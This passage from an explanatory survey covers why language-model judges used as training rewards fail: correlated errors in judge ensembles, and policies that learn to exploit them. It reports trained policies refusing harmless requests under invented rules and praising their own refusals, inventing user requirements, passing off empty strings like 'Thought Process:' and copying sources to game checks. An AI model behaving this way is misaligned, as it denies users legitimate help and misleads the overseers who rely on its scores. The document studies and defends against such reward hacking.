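| Judges | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.7 |
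|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 9 | 9 | 5 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| No limit | No limit | 10 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

The effective number of votes can't exceed 1/ρ, so adding judges soon stops helping. The formula also covers only how errors vary from item to item. If every judge accepts 60% of flawed work, the average acceptance rate stays at 60% even when the errors are independent.

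Asking one judge repeatedly gives especially little new information. In their July 2026 audit of judge reliability, Yang and colleagues sampled several verdicts from the same model on LLMBar, the benchmark of misleading pairs. The correlation was 0.94–0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66–0.71 for MiniMax models. Five verdicts from a Qwen3 model therefore gave barely more information than one. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy rose from 46.3% with one verdict to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Ensembles that mixed model families also did worse than they would have if their judges' errors were independent.

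In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine judges from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The test used 1,000 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, which makes the nine worth 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, while a simulation with independent errors predicted about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of pairs, compared with about 0.02% if their errors were independent.

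Judges from different developers still made correlated errors. The correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Rewording the prompt changed almost nothing, and asking for reasoning raised the average correlation to 0.46. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy barely helped.

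People often disagree about these sentence pairs, so some of the judges' apparent errors may be defensible readings. But the nine judges together were worth about the same number of votes, 2.0, on 1,000 comparisons from the benchmark RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers.

The best single judge matched or beat the majority vote on all four datasets that Kohli used, but a developer needs labels to know which judge is best. On the first dataset, a judge picked at random would be right 67.5% of the time on average, 4.5 points less than the majority vote.

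Other panels have similar correlations. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, used a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt, equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation between members was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. The panel still outperformed each of its members.

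Using better models in an ensemble may not keep its judges from making the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language-model judges and decision models, a different kind of judge.

### Why plausible errors pass every judge

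If judges without a reference answer rate plausibility instead of correctness, as Zhou argues, they will also share errors, because a wrong answer that looks right will tend to fool all of them. The argument has two assumptions:

1. A single quantity s measures how plausible a wrong answer looks, and no judge becomes less likely to accept an answer as s rises.
2. Once s is fixed, the judges' verdicts are independent.

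Let qᵢ(s) be the probability that judge i accepts a wrong answer with plausibility s. If all judges must accept, the ensemble's FPR is the average of the product of these probabilities over all wrong answers. Because the probabilities rise and fall together,

FPR of the ensemble ≥ FPR₁ × FPR₂ × … × FPRₙ.

The right-hand side is what independent judges would achieve. For example, suppose half of a policy's wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges accepts 90% of those and 30% of the other wrong ones, for an FPR of 60%. Three independent judges with that FPR would all accept the same wrong answer 22% of the time, but these three do so 38% of the time, the average of 0.9³ and 0.3³. If training makes all the wrong answers plausible, the figure rises to 73%.

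The argument extends to any rule under which an extra approval can never turn acceptance into rejection, such as a majority vote or a veto. No such rule will accept fewer wrong answers when those answers become more plausible. A rule that penalizes disagreement may not meet this condition, because raising one judge's already high score may lower the total. But the penalty is zero when all judges give the same high score, so it offers no protection in that case.

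The second assumption favours the ensemble, since any further similarity between the judges would make the ensemble accept more. The first is more open to dispute, because judges may find different things plausible, and a judge that works out the answer itself doesn't rely on plausibility alone.

### Three model families against trained errors

Zhou tested the argument on Qwen3-4B's answers to grade-school maths problems, before and after the model had trained on its own verdicts. The ensemble accepted an answer only if Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B all accepted it. In the run reported in most detail, it accepted 44% of wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards. Across three runs, the average after training was 65%. The gap between the ensemble's acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers fell from 31 percentage points to 9.

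In the detailed run, Llama alone accepted 57% of the trained wrong answers, and adding the other two judges caught almost none of these. The judges were moderately correlated (0.29–0.38). All three accepted 581 wrong answers. Independent judges with the same error rates would all have accepted about 497, or 47%, so most of the ensemble's failure came from how lenient each judge had become on the trained answers.

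When the ensemble supplied the training reward, the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy stayed the same. The FPR of a fourth judge, Qwen3-14B, which was not used in this training, rose from 56% to 85%. It had risen only to 77% when the policy trained on Qwen3-14B's own verdicts. Training against three judges at once seems to have taught the policy errors that are convincing more generally. However, the fourth judge belongs to the same family as one of the three, and these figures come from a sample of 128 questions.

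The ensemble was more useful on programs written by a policy that had not been trained against a judge. Individually, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B accepted 45%, 60% and 26% of the wrong programs, and only 16% were accepted by all three. That is 2.4 times the rate expected if the judges' errors were independent, but well below the 26% that the strictest judge accepted alone.

### What agreement can't reveal

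Developers may be tempted to treat disagreement between judges as a warning and agreement as reassurance. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why this can fail. They split each judge's error into a part that all judges share and a part specific to that judge. If the parts are independent,

variance of the mean score's error = Var(shared part) + Var(specific part)/n,

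average disagreement = ((n − 1)/n) × Var(specific part).

Averaging more judges reduces only the errors specific to each judge, and disagreement among judges measures only those errors. If every judge overrates a response by two points, their scores are the same as if the response were two points better. A developer can't use the scores alone to distinguish these cases, and needs an outside check, such as human labels or tests.

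Afrin and Shihab also tried combining up to five judges on 120 maths questions, with 32 answers each from a very small model. Selecting the answer with the highest mean score from all five judges gave a correct answer on 10% of the questions, about 3 percentage points more than single judges averaged. The mean score also overstated the quality of the selected answers by less than single judges' scores did. None of the more elaborate rules clearly beat the mean. The small model got only 3% of its answers right, so the test provides little evidence about stronger policies.

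### Two or three judges with different leanings

The October 2026 comparison of judge designs by Vaugrante and Hagendorff is more favourable to ensembles. When they averaged the ratings of three judges built on different models, the average bias was 37% lower than a single judge's for sentiment and 35% lower for toxicity. Adding the second judge brought the biggest improvement, and judges beyond the third added little. They recommend using two or three models.

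Most of the benefit came from using different models. When the three judges used different models but the same prompt and scale, the reductions were still 28% and 19%. Varying only the scale lowered toxicity bias by 25%, but the reduction was less than 5% when the researchers left out the −3 to 3 scale, which had made judges overrate toxicity.

This result is compatible with the others because some models tended to give ratings that were too high and others too low, so averaging cancelled part of the bias. Judges that over-approve mostly err in the same direction, so averaging them cancels much less. The biases were also small to begin with, about 0.07 points for sentiment and 0.16 for toxicity on a seven-point scale, and nobody had optimised the sentences to fool the judges.

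### Judges that fail for different reasons

An ensemble helps most when its members fail for different reasons. Using judges from different developers may not be enough. In a vote that Yue and Vance tested, five judges from different developers rejected many of the same correct answers. It matters more that the judges use different evidence or methods. For example, one judge might read the agent's account of its work while another checks the files the agent produced.

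Suppose an ensemble accepts a program only when every member accepts it, and its two judges each accept 90% of the wrong programs a policy writes. Even if the judges never reject the same wrong program, 80% of the wrong programs pass both. Adding a test suite that 30% of the wrong programs pass lowers the share accepted to 30% or less, regardless of the judges' decisions. To filter well, the ensemble has to include at least one member that rejects most of the flawed work the policy produces. But it also rejects every correct program that any member rejects.

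A developer can check for shared errors by measuring the fraction of known flawed candidates that all the judges accept and comparing it with the product of their separate FPRs. The sample should include outputs from a policy that has already trained against the ensemble. Zhou's three judges looked considerably safer on the original policy's answers than they proved to be after training.

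## Stronger judges and judges trained on their own failures

If several judges share a blind spot, a developer may prefer to improve a single judge by making it larger, having it reason before it scores, or training it on cases it got wrong. A stronger judge helps to some extent. In the rubric experiments, GPT-OSS-120B gave undeserved credit far less often than GPT-4o-mini. But Liu and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B as their most trusted judge, and a policy with 8 billion parameters learned to get undeserved high scores from it.

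### Small judges trained to imitate a large one

Liu and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B score responses from 0 to 9 and used about 164,000 of these examples to train smaller judges, built on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some of the small judges learned to give the score directly. Others first imitated the large judge's written reasoning and then practised with reinforcement learning. If ŝ is the small judge's score and s the large judge's, the reward for this practice was

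1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81.

Missing by one point cost about 0.01 and missing by three cost 0.11, while an unusable score earned −1.

Each small judge then supplied the reward for training policies from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. The large judge periodically scored the policies' responses to 1,000 new requests.

Most policies trained with a non-reasoning judge eventually received its top score of 9. The large judge's scores rose and then fell, as the gold scores had in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Training with a larger judge delayed the fall and raised the peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent the fall.

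With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the large judge's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply. With a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, they still fell in the end. By these scores alone, reasoning appeared to have solved the problem at the two larger sizes.

### The refusal that scored well

The Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had learned to refuse harmless requests, cite an invented rule against them, and praise its own refusal. It did this consistently in the 100 examples Liu and colleagues inspected by hand. The large judge's prompt already included an instruction that responses crafted to win a high score deserve a very low one. Several further changes to the prompt, some aimed specifically at this trick, didn't help.

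The trick also worked on a judge not used in training. In the public benchmark Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with a baseline model's. The policy scored 89.6% on the creative writing tasks, above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and o4-mini (79.8%), and 39.1% on the harder technical prompts. Policies trained from the two Qwen models scored lower.

A Llama policy trained with a pairwise reasoning judge did even better, scoring 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, about the same as OpenAI's o3. Its responses included made-up requirements that they met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own.

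Short experiments can miss this kind of failure. Agnihotri and Kapoor saw no exploitation of their much larger judge, but they trained for 100 steps, and the steep rise here began several hundred steps later.

### Why the test set gave no warning

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured how well each small judge agreed with the large one on 738 examples. They used Krippendorff's alpha, scaled so that 0 means chance agreement and 100 means perfect agreement.

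| Small judge | Agreement | Large judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the large judge | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, trained by reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, imitated the large judge first | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, imitated the large judge first | 89.3 | Kept rising |

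The third and fourth judges agreed with the large judge equally well, but the policies trained with them differed widely. The judge with the highest agreement was among those that failed.

Part of the reason is that the examples were ordinary responses from a pool of language models, similar to the ones the judges had trained on. A policy in training moves towards whatever its judge overrates, and 738 ordinary examples will contain few if any of those responses. The judge that accepted "Thought Process:" had also done well on ordinary answers.

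The other problem is that a mistake both judges make counts as a success. Liu and colleagues found that scores rose only if the small judge imitated the large judge's reasoning. A small judge that learns to reason like GPT-OSS-120B probably also learns to overlook what GPT-OSS-120B overlooks, so a response that deceives one deceives the other. If so, the last column of the table partly measures how well responses that deceive the small judge also deceive the large one, and is weak evidence of which policies were good.

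More reasoning had a similar effect. When the 8-billion-parameter judge imitated reasoning of about 43 tokens, the policies exploited it severely. The large judge rated the policies higher when the imitated reasoning was about 200 tokens long, and highest when it was about 980.

### Empty answers labelled wrong

A more direct approach is to train the judge on the kind of response it wrongly accepts. Zhao and colleagues started from an existing set of 160,000 answers graded by Qwen2.5-72B, the same model that had accepted "Thought Process:" as an answer. They took 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini answer them step by step, and kept only the first sentence of each answer, which is typically just a statement of what has to be calculated. They labelled all of these sentences wrong, checked that none matched the ten strings they would test with, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B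 on the combined data.

The fairest comparison is with Multi-sub RM, an earlier judge built on the same 7-billion-parameter model and the same 160,000 answers without the fragments. It was already much more robust than most judges, and its weakest results were on NaturalReasoning, a set of open questions from many subjects. These are the false positive rates there:

| Response | 7B, without fragments | 7B, with fragments | 32B, with fragments |
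|---|---|---|---|
| A blank space | 11.5% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ":" | 11.0% | 2.9% | 4.2% |
| "Thought process:" | 10.9% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| "Let's solve this problem step by step." | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| "," | 1.9% | 0.8% | 5.1% |

The fragments contained no bare punctuation, so the 7-billion-parameter judge's improvement on the blank space and the colon means it learned something broader than a list of phrases. The retrained judge also didn't become too strict. Its verdicts agreed with GPT-4o's as closely as Multi-sub RM's did (a kappa of 0.91), and its kappa with human verdicts was 0.90.

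A false positive rate of 2 or 3% should make these strings useless to a policy in most cases, because the judge will usually accept the policy's other work more often. But the test covers only empty answers, and neatly written wrong answers are a separate problem. Zhao and colleagues suggest next studying phrases from the end of a solution, such as claims to have checked the work.

In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, a judge's size and accuracy predicted poorly whether it would resist such strings. The most robust judge was xVerify, a half-billion-parameter model built to verify answers. It accepted each of the 14 strings on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it in six runs. Qwen2.5-7B was about as accurate on ordinary answers (98.7%, against 98.5% for xVerify), but policies exploited it in both runs that started with only two planted patterns.

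### A reward model that searches for its own mistakes

Retraining on failures requires examples of them, and Zhao and colleagues had the benefit of a training run that had already collapsed. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, describe a method called REFORM that uses the reward model to find its own errors. It works as follows:

1. Pick the 5% of training pairs that the reward model gets right most confidently, because earlier work suggests that these influence it most.
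2. Rewrite the preferred response of each pair. A policy trained on the human preferences proposes several likely next tokens, and the search picks one that lowers the reward. The result should still be a good response, but with a bad score.
3. Rewrite the rejected response the opposite way. A policy trained on reversed preferences proposes the tokens, and the search picks ones that raise the reward.
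4. Keep only the rewrites that put the pair in the wrong order, add them to the data with the correct order, and train the reward model again.

Suppose the reward model scores a polite refusal at 2 and a harmful answer at −1. If the search finds an equally good refusal that scores −3, this refusal is added to the training data as the preferred response, paired with the harmful answer as the rejected one.

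The method was tested on two collections of human preferences about helpfulness and safety, with 42,537 and 75,077 training pairs. For preferred responses, the search found errors more effectively than making random changes or asking a language model to vary named features, but for rejected responses it was only about as effective as those methods. The weaker result is the one relevant to over-approval, because a policy learns to produce bad responses that score highly.

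To measure robustness, Pathmanathan and Huang padded test responses, or capitalised, repeated or misspelled harmful words in them, and recorded how much less often the reward model then preferred the right response. On average, the retrained models lost less accuracy than ordinary ones. They stayed as accurate on unaltered pairs, and policies trained or selected with them wrote text that was about as readable, varied and useful as before.

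The main advantage over a hand-made list is that nobody has to name the weaknesses in advance. However, the method assumes that a rewrite by the "good" policy is still good. The experiments used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to check this, so the corrections depend partly on other judges. The four kinds of alteration are also fixed in advance, but a policy under training isn't limited to them.

### What happens after a patch

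In four runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked one pattern by rule. Each run repeated an earlier one in which the policy had exploited the judge, so they show what a policy does when a developer closes one loophole and leaves the rest open.

In two of the runs, the rule blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often. A developer who had tested only the judge would probably have chosen the same patch. The patch did not change the outcome, because the policy had been exploiting another pattern with a higher exposure and did so again.

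In the other two runs, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited before, and another pattern soon took over. In one run, it was the pattern with the next-highest exposure. In the other, it was the pattern with only the third-highest exposure of those that remained. The judge accepted the remaining pattern with the highest exposure 30% of the time, barely above its 26% acceptance rate for all responses, so that pattern gave the policy almost no advantage.

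Four runs with planted patterns suggest that a developer should measure exposure again after each patch, but they can't show how many patches a real judge would need.

### A penalty that moved the problem

A patch can also create a new incentive. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions from retrieved passages. A 7-billion-parameter checker assessed each sentence of the answer, and the reward was the share of sentences that the passages supported.

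Copying a sentence from the passages is the easiest way to pass this test. If c is the share of sentences that the model copies, and the checker finds a share S of copied sentences and a share W of the model's own sentences supported, then

reward = W + c·(S − W).

Suppose S is 95% and W is 80%. If the copied share rises from 40% to 70%, the reward rises from 86% to 90.5%, even though the model's own sentences are no more reliable.

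A more accurate checker wouldn't remove the incentive to copy, because copied sentences really are supported more often. People who labelled a set of such answers found 12.2% of model-written sentences unsupported, compared with 1.9% of copied ones.

These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B on one dataset. "Copied" is the share of the answer's words that match the passages verbatim. The last column measures whether the answer contains the expected facts.

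| Training | Reward | Copied | Words per answer | Refusals | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| GRPO with a copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2 |
| GRPO with a drift penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8 |

The copying penalty worked as intended, but the resulting model was the worst of the four. It declined to answer almost two thirds of the questions. About two thirds of its sentences were empty, meaning that the question alone was enough to support them. For example, it wrote "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

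Pham and colleagues did better by changing what earned a reward. A sentence earns credit only if the model wrote it itself and the passages support it but the question alone doesn't. GRPO then compares individual sentences instead of whole answers, so a copied sentence can't benefit from the good sentences around it. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, the median result was 38% fewer errors in the model's own sentences and 46% more supported sentences of its own. Despite the gain in reliability, two language-model judges rated the answers as a whole about as good as the untrained model's, though better than those from the other training methods.

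### Limiting drift

The last row of that table shows results with the most common safeguard, a penalty for drifting from the original model. The penalty held the level of copying where it started and prevented most of the damage, but the answers still became shorter and emptier, and their exact-match score ended below the untrained model's.

In the simplest version of the method, training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model. The best policy for this objective multiplies the original probability of each response by a factor proportional to

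exp(reward / β).

Suppose a trick gets a reward of 1, ordinary responses get 0, and the original model produces the trick once in a million responses. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the trick by about 22,000, so the fully trained policy uses it about 2% of the time. With β = 0.05, it uses the trick more than 99% of the time. A larger β would suppress the trick, but it would suppress useful changes with the same reward just as much, because the penalty depends only on how far the policy has moved from the original model.

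Liu and colleagues tried penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 when training the Llama policy with their 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge. The policy exploited the judge in a similar way at every weight, which agrees with what Gao and colleagues found for reward models. The penalty has had clearer benefits when combined with other measures. For example, Coste and colleagues needed only a small penalty when they used ensembles.

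### Judges that run code

Some judging errors, such as miscounting words, are unrelated to persuasion. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a poem of at least 350 words. A judge that only reads the poem gives its length as 392 words and accepts it, while a judge that counts the words with a line of Python gets 321 and rejects it.

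The judge model TIR-Judge writes short programs, runs them and reads the results before giving a verdict. It learned to do this through reinforcement learning on about 26,000 preference pairs. A wrong verdict earned a reward of 0, and a correct one earned 0.1, or 1 if the judge also followed the required format and its code ran without errors in at most three calls.

On seven judge benchmarks, it beat strong judges that reason only in text by up to 6.4% when scoring single responses and up to 7.7% when comparing two. With 8 billion parameters, it reached 96% of Claude Opus 4's performance at picking the best of several responses. A version that learned only from its own successful attempts did as well as one that had first imitated Gemini 2.5 Flash.

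These scores come from fixed benchmarks, which poorly predicted how Liu and colleagues' judges would perform in training. Running code should still help, because persuasive writing can't change a word count computed by a program. But this protection covers only what the judge chooses to compute. On prompts about safety and general helpfulness, Xu and colleagues withheld full reward if the judge used a tool, so in those areas it remains an ordinary judge.

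### A critic that argues against the answer

Another option is to give the judge better information without changing the judge itself. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which saw no reference answers and stayed the same throughout.

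In the ordinary version, the judge read each solution and voted eight times, and the reward was the share of votes in favour. In the debate version, the model also played a critic who argued that the solution was wrong, and the judge read both the solution and the critique before voting. If a share r of the votes favoured the solution, the reward was r for the solution and 1 − r for the critique. The critic therefore had an incentive to point out errors that the judge might otherwise miss.

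Without the critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy reached a peak and fell. With it, the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. The peak itself was slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%. Training with the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak, since without an answer key nobody can tell when to stop. Some of it may come from slower training, because the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only half of each batch on solutions. Slower training wouldn't obviously explain the higher peak.

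The critic can exploit the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit, the critiques kept getting longer and won on almost every problem, right or wrong, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a complicated error. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training without a restriction like this will probably end with the critic exploiting the judge.

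### Updating the judge during training

All the judges so far stayed fixed while the policy learned. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) trains the two together. The judge learns to tell reference answers from the policy's answers, and the policy's reward is the probability the judge gives that its answer is a reference. If the judge sees equally many of both, its training pushes that probability towards

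P(reference | answer) = f / (f + g),

where f is how often the answer occurs among the references and g is how often the policy produces it.

This makes overused tricks lose their value. Suppose an opening phrase occurs in 2% of reference answers and 2% of the policy's. Based on the phrase alone, an answer that contains it has a 50% probability of being a reference answer. If the policy starts using the phrase in half of its answers, that probability falls to 0.02/0.52, or about 4%, once the judge has adjusted. A fixed judge would keep giving the phrase the same reward.

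However, if the judge improves so fast that it recognises every answer the policy writes, all of them get a reward near zero and the policy has nothing to learn from. The method therefore skips some of the judge's updates, smooths the others, and penalises the policy for drifting. The method also needs reference answers, which many open-ended tasks lack. Its reward measures resemblance to those answers, so a wrong answer that closely resembles a reference can still score well.

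Kenton and colleagues expect debate to keep working better than updated reward models as policies become more capable, because the critic is the policy itself and improves along with it. Their experiments didn't compare the two directly.
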